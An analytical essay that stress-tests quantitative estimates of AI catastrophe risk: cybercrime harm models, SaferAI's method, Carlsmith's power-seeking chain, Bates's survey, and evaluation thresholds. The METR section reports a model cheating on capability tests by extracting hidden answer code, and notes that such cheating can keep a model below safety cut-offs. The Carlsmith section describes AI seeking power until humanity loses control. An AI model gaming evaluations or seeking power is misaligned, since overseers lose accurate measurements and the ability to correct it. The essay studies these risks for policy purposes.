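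Switching between functional forms also can't show the effect of a form that the model leaves out. A switch between adding and multiplying gives two versions of what happens when the levee fails, and in both, one breach has no effect on the chance of another. If a breach weakens the rest of the levee, neither setting will show it.

Having a second team build its own model from the same evidence can help show what a conclusion depends on. Saltelli and colleagues note that different teams can build quite different models from the same data. A pathway that appears in only one of the models is easy to spot. But if neither team knows about the dam, their models may agree closely, and the agreement will look like confirmation even though both models omit the dam.

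## Do published estimates of AI catastrophe survive these tests?

To test an estimate, an outsider needs its formula and inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) provides both for a model of AI-assisted cybercrime. Its headline estimate is that criminals would do an extra $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use, through a public interface, an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

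### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

The model divides cybercrime into ten pathways, from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks by states on national infrastructure. A pathway's expected harm is the number of attacks a year, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the average harm of a success. AI brings new attacks, which the model counts as a share *q* of the existing number *N*. If *P* is the success probability of the new attacks and *h* the harm per success, the added harm is

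$$\Delta H = \sum_j q_j N_j P_j h_j$$

For phishing, the model has 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 20%, or 16 million attempts. Of these, 12% succeed, at $10,000 each, which comes to $19.2 billion. The ten pathways fall into four groups:

| Attacks | New attacks, as a share of existing ones | Success rate of new attacks | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and common malware | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
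| Business fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.3 billion |
| Break-ins at large companies | 10% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |

Anterola and colleagues call the first two groups commodity attacks. These make up 73% of the total.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. The total harm without AI, $500 billion a year, is an outside estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the authors' own judgments, as they say repeatedly.

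They also chose the inputs for the ten pathways so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. As a result, some of the inputs cancel out. The added harm on any pathway equals its harm without AI, times *q*, times the ratio of the new success rate to the old one. For phishing, this is $80 billion × 0.2 × (0.12 ÷ 0.10), again $19.2 billion. If a researcher found that phishing costs its victims $5,000 instead of $10,000, the authors would have to double the number of attempts to keep the $80 billion, and the added harm would stay the same. The results therefore depend on how they divide the $500 billion, how many new attacks they expect, and how much more often the new attacks succeed than the old ones.

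The estimate depends little on the network test. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that finished the attack in two of ten attempts, gets a total of $55.9 billion. A model that never finished would still get $49.9 billion, because the estimated harm from commodity attacks doesn't depend on the test. That is about 50 times the paper's reference of $1 billion a year, which comes from the laws of California and New York.

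### Moving several inputs together

The authors ran two checks. They moved the harm without AI from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they supposed that defenders who use AI prevent 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the added harm from commodity attacks. They changed one input at a time, but it takes only a few multiplications to combine the two checks (in billions of dollars a year):

| Added commodity harm prevented | $100 billion without AI | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
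| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Half | 8.6 | 43.1 | 86.1 |
| All | 3.65 | 18.25 | 36.5 |

Every figure is above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access holds under both checks together. It wouldn't hold if the reference were $10 billion. If harm without AI is $100 billion, the total falls below $10 billion once defenders prevent 36% of the added commodity harm.

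Almost all of the $3.65 billion comes from break-ins at large companies, so it is sensitive to the 60% success rate. It drops below $1 billion if the rate is under about 16%. The 60% rate is based on only ten attempts, six of which succeeded, but its 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% is entirely above 16%.

But the paper's appendix contains a second estimate of the same probability, 8.4%, which is below 16%. It comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, such as gaining access, moving through the network and extracting data. Using 8.4% reduces the $3.65 billion to $0.55 billion. The paper describes the sevenfold gap between the estimates as an open question and leaves the 8.4% out of its totals.

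Whether 8.4% is a fair input depends on who carries out the new attacks. The authors assume that half of all such break-ins succeed without AI. If the phase-by-phase method showed that this rate is also too high, they would have to raise the number of attempts or the cost of each success to get back to $500 billion, and most of the $18 billion would return. The 8.4% figure makes sense only if criminals who are new to this kind of attack fail much more often than experienced ones. The authors assume this for elite attacks, where they expect AI to attract less skilled people who mostly fail.

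Two changes to the form of the model affect the result even more. The headline figure counts only new attacks, so it assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from AI. If existing criminals also reached the higher success rates on the six pathways below the elite level, the added harm would be $164 billion. Counting their gains is closer to the paper's general formula, which subtracts all harm without AI from all harm with it.

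The second change is to let defensive use of AI reduce existing commodity attacks, which cost $260 billion in the model. In Anterola and colleagues' check, AI can at most cancel the new commodity attacks. If defenders cancelled those and also cut existing commodity crime by 7%, they would save about $18 billion more and bring the net harm to zero. The paper says clearly that it estimates gross harm and that a model of the defensive side is necessary. Without one, we can't tell from its result whether public access would do more harm than good.

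They also acknowledge that they compare a yearly total with a limit on single incidents, since both laws are about the damage from one event. Of the ten pathways, only disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise have an average cost above $1 billion per success. With the paper's inputs, public access adds one success of either kind about every 380 years, compared with about seven a year without AI. By these estimates, public access adds $67.9 billion in expected harm but barely changes the chance of a billion-dollar incident. The model may understate that change, because it has only an average cost for each pathway and can't show how often a smaller attack grows into a huge one.

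### Why the verdict on trusted access is fragile

The paper also estimates the harm that would remain if only approved customers could use the model (trusted access). It multiplies each pathway's harm by an exposure factor, which is 100% for public access. Under trusted access, the factor ranges from 0.1% for the least skilled criminals to 0.9% for attackers of large companies and 9% for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers. The total is $0.32 billion a year, or $0.63 billion if cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion. Both totals are below the reference.

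No measurements support these factors. If attackers of large companies kept 4.7% of their public access instead of 0.9%, the total would reach $1 billion. If harm without AI were $1 trillion, 1.9% would be enough. A few front companies that pass the identity check could cause such a difference.

The formula for the exposure factor also contains an additive term:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

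*A* is the share of attackers who get access, *C* the share of the model's capability that the safeguards leave them, *T* how much they can use it, *D* how often misuse goes undetected, and *L* leakage. Lowering any of the first four shrinks their product but doesn't change *L*. If leakage were 1.5% on every pathway, the added harm would reach $1 billion even with perfect identity checks. A company could therefore spend heavily on screening its customers and still miss the target because of one stolen copy of the model.

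Anterola and colleagues treat the trusted-access result as a target for auditors and don't claim that any real safeguards achieve it. They also postponed calculating how the ranges of all the inputs combine, so the $67.9 billion figure has no interval. The table above shows only a small sample of the combinations that an interval would cover.

### SaferAI's method

The missing step is part of the method on which the cyber model builds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it for SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI. It has six steps:

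1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
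6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation over the experts' ranges to get a distribution of damage.

SaferAI applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one of them, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. They answered twice, with a discussion in between. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI used language models to estimate the other eight scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the models' probabilities roughly matched the experts', but the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were lower.

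For the ransomware scenario, median yearly damage rises when attackers have the best AI systems of late 2025, and rises again for a hypothetical system that solves every task in the two tests SaferAI used. The uncertainty grows too. Damage depends much more on scores in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, than on scores in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models already solve about 93% of it, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between levels of danger.

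The results also depend on the assumption that the inputs are independent. Suppose that each of the four quantities in step 2 is log-normally distributed, with a 90% interval from a third of its median to three times its median. If they are independent, the 90% interval for the damage runs from a ninth of its median to nine times its median. If they all rise and fall together, it runs from 1/81 to 81 times the median. The median is the same in both cases, but expected damage is 2.4 times the median in the first and 35 times in the second. The median alone is therefore a poor guide to expected harm. This matters because Murray and colleagues want results that people can compare with limits on risk, such as a statement that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion with 90% confidence.

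The four quantities probably move together. When attacks become more profitable, more criminals attempt them. Victims who lose more also spend more on protection, which works in the other direction, but SaferAI's models keep defences constant. Experts could allow for such reactions if they were asked directly for the total damage. However, SaferAI found that experts can answer narrow questions more easily, and worries that each would have a different scenario in mind when answering a broad one. But experts who agree on every narrow question may still disagree with how the modeller combines the answers, and the simulated interval leaves that disagreement out. Asking both kinds of question and comparing the results would show how large it is. SaferAI would like to do this but hasn't yet had the time or money.

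SaferAI hasn't checked its models against real incidents either, though for cybercrime this is possible in principle. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly statistics show no change, something is clearly wrong with the model.

### Why biology produced no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before the calculation, which requires a number of attacks, a probability of success and a death toll. In modern times there have been practically no sophisticated attacks to count, nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the death toll would be hypothetical. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

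Step 4 also lacks a good indicator. A good one would be a test that leading models haven't already mastered, that independent groups have validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. No known test meets all three conditions. Anthropic's trials come closest. They compare how well people plan an attack with and without AI help. Plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as the level of concern. The second result is just below that, but the samples were small and the company gave no uncertainty intervals, so the true ratio could be on either side of 2. Even a precise ratio wouldn't yield an expected death toll, because nobody knows the probability it would multiply.

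The form of the model is also in dispute. It divides an attack into six stages and multiplies their probabilities, so an attack can be no more likely than its least likely stage. If attackers already manage the planning half the time, perfect help with planning can at most double their overall chance. This is reassuring as long as the laboratory work and the release remain difficult. But attackers may have several ways to obtain a pathogen or spread it. If there are three independent ways to spread it, each with a 5% chance, the stage succeeds 14% of the time, and the whole attack is nearly three times as likely as with a single route. The paper leaves open whether such routes can replace one another.

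### Carlsmith's six steps

For the risk that AI systems themselves take control, the best-known calculation is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asks whether such a catastrophe will happen by 2070 and divides the question into six steps:

1. People can build AI systems that plan ahead, understand their strategic situation and match or exceed humans at important tasks.
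2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look useful.
4. Some systems of the second kind cause enormous damage after people deploy them.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

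He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, so he could multiply the estimates even if the steps are linked. The product was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

The fourth step contains an outcome threshold of $1 trillion of damage. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article about an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, reports that workshop participants thought this threshold fit some scenarios poorly. For example, an AI system might gain power legally and gradually because people give it more and more responsibility, which could end in the same loss of control without causing $1 trillion of damage. Participants also asked whether money spent on defence counts towards the trillion. Someone who applies the threshold strictly will give the fourth step a lower probability than someone who treats it as a rough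 description.

### One survey, several answers

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Bates, examines how uncertainty about the probability of each step affects this chain. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least partly expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that people will build such AI, dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded cases in which somebody deliberately orders an AI system to cause a catastrophe. The average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

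Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or above. From this, Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

An example with two steps shows how one set of beliefs can produce such different figures. Suppose each step's probability is either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the steps vary independently, the overall risk is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half and 81% in a quarter. If they always vary together, it is 1% in half of cases and 81% in the other half.

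| Summary | Steps vary independently | Steps vary together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 25% | 41% |
| Geometric mean | 9% | 9% |
| Share of cases below 10% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of cases below 3% | 25% | 50% |

The mean for independent steps is 25%, exactly what someone would get by ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 50% by 50%. This holds in general, because

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \mathrm{cov}(x, y)$$

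and the covariance is zero for independent steps. Bates drew each step independently, so the simulation could not lower the average risk. It changed how the risk is spread around the average, with many low results and a few very high ones. The 18.7% and the 1.6% are two summaries of the same answers.

Some researchers think that catastrophe is the default and that several things must all go right to prevent it. Under that assumption, the same uncertainty raises the median risk instead of lowering it. If each of two necessary safeguards in the two-step example has either a 10% or a 90% chance of working, the median risk of catastrophe is 91% and the mean is 75%, compared with 9% and 25% in the original version. In both versions, adding uncertainty shifts the median but leaves the mean unchanged. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows the median falling with Carlsmith's own numbers,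 from 5% to about 0.75%, when there is more uncertainty about each step.

### Which summary should guide a decision?

According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, decisions should be based on the mean risk. Suppose that a safeguard costs 12 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100, and that the risk is 1%, 9% or 81% with the chances above. Without the safeguard, the average loss is 25. An official who goes by the median risk of 9% expects to lose only 9 and doesn't buy the safeguard, though buying it would save 13 on average.

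Bates borrowed the method from a paper on extraterrestrial life by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who wanted to know how likely it is that humanity is alone in the galaxy. The share of low results was the right measure for that question, because a large average number of civilisations may come from a few cases with millions of them. For AI, however, the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability is an average over all cases, including those with a very high risk.

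Bates's call for research into which kind of world we live in is better justified. If the official in the example could learn the true risk before deciding, she would buy the safeguard only when the risk is 81%. Her average cost would fall from 12 to 7.75, so the information is worth up to 4.25. That value can't be calculated from the mean alone.

Whether the survey describes different worlds is less clear. A respondent's 60% expresses how strongly that person believes something. Combining one person's answer on the third step with another's on the fifth can produce an overall risk that nobody in the survey believes. People who expect AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, and drawing answers separately for each step ignores that connection. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

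The estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report suggest that drawing each step independently could have a large effect. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts the median of the reviewers' estimates at 9.15%. When it instead fits a distribution to their answers for each of the six steps and draws from each independently, the median is about 1%. The independent draws probably explain much of the gap. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers in Bates's survey and examining the 42 products would show how large the effect is there, because this keeps any links between the steps in a person's thinking.

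### Moving the 3% line

The 3% threshold in Bates's conclusion came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that ran the essay contest the piece was entered in. The fund had named 3% as a risk low enough to change its plans. About 38% of the simulations fall in the lowest category on Bates's chart and about 13% fall between that category and 3%, so about 51% are below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would turn this bare majority into a minority.

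Bates repeated the simulation with only the self-described experts, and again with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, scaled up to match the fund's average. In both cases only 35 to 40% of the results were below 3%. Bates counts this as support because low results are common in all three versions. That is a fair reading of the general pattern, but the claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% fails in both repeat simulations.

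The geometric mean depends on another cut-off. Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, because the spreadsheet had to convert the answers to odds. A 0% answer would otherwise bring the geometric mean to zero. Suppose ten of the 252 answers were 0%. Replacing them with 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the geometric mean from 1.6% to 0.9% without any change in the respondents' beliefs, while the ordinary mean would hardly move.

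One of Bates's checks could not have failed. Because some steps may belong together, Bates merged them into a four-step model and found that the geometric mean barely changed. The geometric mean of a product always equals the product of the geometric means, whether or not the steps are linked, so merging two of a respondent's answers by multiplying them can change the overall geometric mean only through random variation in the draws.

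A different change to the model's form did lower the estimated risk, from 9.8% to 6.7%. In a later model, Bates added competing events that could come before the catastrophe, such as a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, while keeping the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages. Carlsmith's chain doesn't include competing events, so putting ranges on its six probabilities could not have revealed the difference.

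### Which claims hold

The tests sort the main claims as follows. "Never tested" means nobody has yet done the calculation or collected the data that could prove the claim wrong.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public access to a Mythos-level model adds over $1 billion of gross harm a year | Survives both of the authors' checks together | Fails only with a further change, such as a success rate below 16% at large companies |
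| It adds over $10 billion | Flips | Harm without AI of $100 billion and a 36% cut in added commodity harm are enough |
| Trusted access keeps the added harm below $1 billion | Flips | Leakage of 1.5% is enough |
| Public access does more harm than good | Never tested | The model leaves out most of the benefit to defenders |
| SaferAI's damage estimates for ransomware | Never tested | No comparison with real incidents, and no linked inputs |
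| Independent uncertainty about the steps leaves the average risk unchanged | Survives | It follows from the formula for the mean |
| The risk is more likely than not below 3% | Flips | It fails among Bates's experts and with Carlsmith's reviewers |
| Carlsmith's 5%, later 10% | Never tested as a level | Changes of form move it, but no record can show which form is right |

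## How should a cut-off be set when a decision depends on it?

The estimated harm from AI-assisted cybercrime under trusted access can be above or below $1 billion a year, depending on guesses about how well safeguards work. Companies deciding whether to release a model will often have only estimates like this. They need a rule, set in advance, for what to measure, where to set the cut-off, and what to do when they can't tell from the measurement which side a model is on.

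### Thresholds for risk and for capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare two main kinds of decision threshold. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might forbid a release that raises the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and requires extra safety measures once a model can do it. (Some laws also set thresholds for the computing power used in training, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Koessler and colleagues would use these only to pick out models that need a closer look.)

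Risk thresholds are easier to justify than capability thresholds because they directly limit what people want to avoid. They also let a company measure the risks of cyberattacks and pandemics in the same unit, so that it doesn't accidentally accept far more danger from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after it sees the estimate, but the company can still bias the estimate, which is easy when there is little data. Capability tests give more certain results than risk estimates do, although a capable model may do little harm if no attacker can access it.

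Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would set a risk threshold, use a risk model to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed it, and require safety measures at that level. The risk estimate should inform this choice but not determine it. If the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate, it could leave the capability threshold where it is. If the estimated risk of a particular release is too high, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but the estimate alone wouldn't block the release.

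This is a reasonable response to estimates that can change tenfold with one assumption. But every estimate of AI risk is open to doubt, so a company can always find a reason to set one aside. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally define risk thresholds, because the public would bear much of the harm from too lenient a threshold.

### What other industries tolerate

Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected examples:

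| Event | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Accident that kills 1,000 people, transport of dangerous substances (UK) | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
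| Accident that kills 1,000 people, fixed installations and tunnels (Switzerland) | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British rule allows a chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths that is 100,000 times as high as the Swiss rule allows. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. The maritime industry did, by calculating aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, for each death it risks. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

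A limit also has to specify which harms it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If an AI company set a limit of 30 in a million for each of ten risks, it would accept a total risk of up to 300 in a million.

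Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. For accidents that kill 10*N* people, the Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability to

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

Suppose a safety limit allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills at least 10 people, and requires that chance to be 100 times lower for each tenfold increase in deaths. Suppose also that a hazard has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of killing at least 10 people, and that accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare. The hazard is 100 times below the limit at 10 deaths, exactly at the limit at 1,000 deaths, and ten times above it at 10,000. For a hazard like this, meeting the limit at one size of accident is little evidence of meeting it at larger sizes.

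### What AI companies have put in writing

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from the practices of other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm but did not say how likely it could be before the company would act. No company said how well its safeguards had to work either, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

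These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also build on earlier work by one of the paper's authors, so a company with a different approach to risk could lose points for that alone. But anyone can check the policies and confirm that the numbers are missing.

Companies word their capability thresholds differently, and the wording affects which results trigger a response. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack, but Anterola and colleagues point out that this result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its cyber category in February.

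One of the few numerical triggers concerns AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Anterola and colleagues propose a common version for all companies, which is met when a model speeds up progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. Their threshold is precise, but by the time those three months have passed, the field has made at least fifteen months of normal progress.

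The law gives companies little reason to set precise thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but not for missing an industry-wide standard. A vague threshold is therefore safer for the company than a precise one, because it is harder to prove that the company crossed it.

Most policies are also vague about what happens if safeguards aren't good enough. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites US government guidance that, when catastrophic risks are present, developers should stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had not clearly committed to this. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

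### How scoring changes a measurement

A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold only if the test gives stable results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their 50% *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), the current set contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more.

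In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how the scoring treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
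| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Under a rule that required stronger safeguards at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the cut-off if cheating counted as failure and above it otherwise, and both published intervals contain 24 hours. The ranking also depends on how cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, under the usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

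Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether a model will do the work properly. It suits a safety rule less well, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. The more it cheats, the less capable it appears and the less likely it is to trigger safeguards. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, since reading the answer to a week-long task doesn't show that it can do a week's work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

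METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not at OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results from OpenAI, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The same measure is more useful when a model is far from any plausible threshold. METR estimated that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and used this to support its judgment that the model was low-risk. The whole range would fall below a threshold of 24 hours.

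### Half the time or four times in five

METR also reports an 80% time horizon. For each AI model, it fits a curve in which the probability of success *p* depends on the length of the task *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

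METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, *h*, at 11 hours 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The model is therefore above a five-hour threshold at 50% success and well below it at 80%.

Those two figures correspond to a β of about 0.58, which would put the 99% horizon at about 16 seconds and the 10% horizon at over 500 hours. Neither horizon is credible. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and the 10% horizon is far beyond its longest tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. The lack of a credible 10% horizon is a problem for safety rules, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a low success rate. Ten independent attempts at 20% each give an 89% chance of at least one success.

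The 50% horizon can fall when a model improves, which is a problem for rules based on it. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its midpoint toward shorter tasks. Under a rule that required safeguards above a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the improved model would have been exempt.

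Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowers the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects this shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, since most of the difference comes from five public research tasks on which the model did very well. In an earlier note, METR (2026) wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, but a rule with a single cut-off makes such differences matter.

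### A trigger based on one completed attack

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a trigger that doesn't require fitting a curve. A company would register a number of attempts in advance, then run its model on the simulated network attack that many times. Each attempt would use the same software and have a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Extra safeguards would apply once the lower confidence bound on the completion rate rises above zero.

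They use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a 95% interval, this is the completion rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. After one success in *n* trials, the bound is the *p* that solves

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 0.025$$

With one success, the bound is 0.25% for 10 trials and 0.025% for 100. It stays above zero however many trials there are, and is zero only if there are no successes. The rule therefore requires just one success. Anterola and colleagues added the bound so that the result wouldn't depend on one noisy trial, but it still does.

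A genuine success proves that the completion rate isn't zero, so the rule can't produce a false alarm in that sense. It can easily miss a capable model, though. If the true completion rate is *p*, the chance of triggering the safeguards is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| True completion rate | 10 trials | 30 trials | 100 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

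A company that wants to avoid safeguards would choose to run few trials. Registering the number in advance stops it from quitting early, but it can still register only ten. The rule needs to specify the number of trials, because changing it from a hundred to ten in effect changes the threshold.

The cut-off also needs to specify the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report that performance rises by up to 59% as the budget grows from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. If its completion rate rises from 2% to 6%, for example, the chance of triggering the safeguards in ten trials rises from 18% to 46%. Without a fixed budget, companies could stay below the cut-off by testing with fewer tokens. But attackers aren't bound by the budget, and if tokens become cheaper, they will be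 able to afford longer attempts than the test allows, so someone would have to raise the budget from time to time.

If a model reaches the end of the simulated attack by exploiting a fault in the simulation, that one attempt decides the outcome, so the scoring rule must specify beforehand whether it counts.

The proposal does handle uncertainty about a model's completion rate well. Mythos Preview had three completions in ten attempts in an early report and six in a later one. A cut-off of 50% would have produced opposite results for the two reports, but a cut-off of one completion triggers the safeguards in both cases.

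Anterola and colleagues don't derive the trigger from their estimates of harm, and they write that it would stand even if those estimates changed. They could hardly have derived it from them, because their model puts the added harm from public access far above $1 billion a year even for an AI model that never completes the attack. A strict limit of $1 billion would require safeguards at every score on this test, including zero. The best-developed example therefore still lacks the step from a risk threshold to a capability threshold that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

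### How much doubt should be enough?

Every cut-off implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost *F*, that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs *M*, and that safeguards work perfectly. If *q* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when $qM > (1-q)F$, or

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If it is 999 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. Waiting until the probability reaches 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe when the miss could be a catastrophe.

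For the network attack, suppose that before any tests a model is equally likely to have a completion rate of 20% or zero. After ten failures, the probability that the rate is 20% is still 9.7%. With a cut-off of 5%, the safeguards should stay in place until the model has failed 14 times. The July proposal would apply no safeguards in either case.

A precautionary rule could instead use the upper confidence bound, and require safeguards unless that bound is below, say, 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its completion rate as below 5%. But the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for no successes in ten trials is 31%, and bringing it below 5% takes at least 72 failures in a row. This rule also changes the company's incentives, because a company that runs few trials can't show enough certainty to avoid the safeguards. But it would be expensive,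 and some harmless models would need safeguards only because their developers couldn't afford enough trials.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues suggest simulating how much an AI model multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and applying safeguards if the 90th percentile of the results exceeds a set ratio, such as 2. A 10% chance of exceeding the ratio would then be enough to require safeguards. This rule puts much more of the burden of proof on the developer than their rule for cyberattacks does, but nobody can apply it yet because the necessary expert estimates don't exist.

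### Bright lines, levels and bands

A bright line, such as one completed attack, has practical advantages that these calculations leave out. An outsider can run the same test on every company's model. Nobody has to explain why the limit is 5% instead of 4% or 6%. A company under pressure to release a model will find it harder to argue away a completed attack than a judgment that the risk is "significant".

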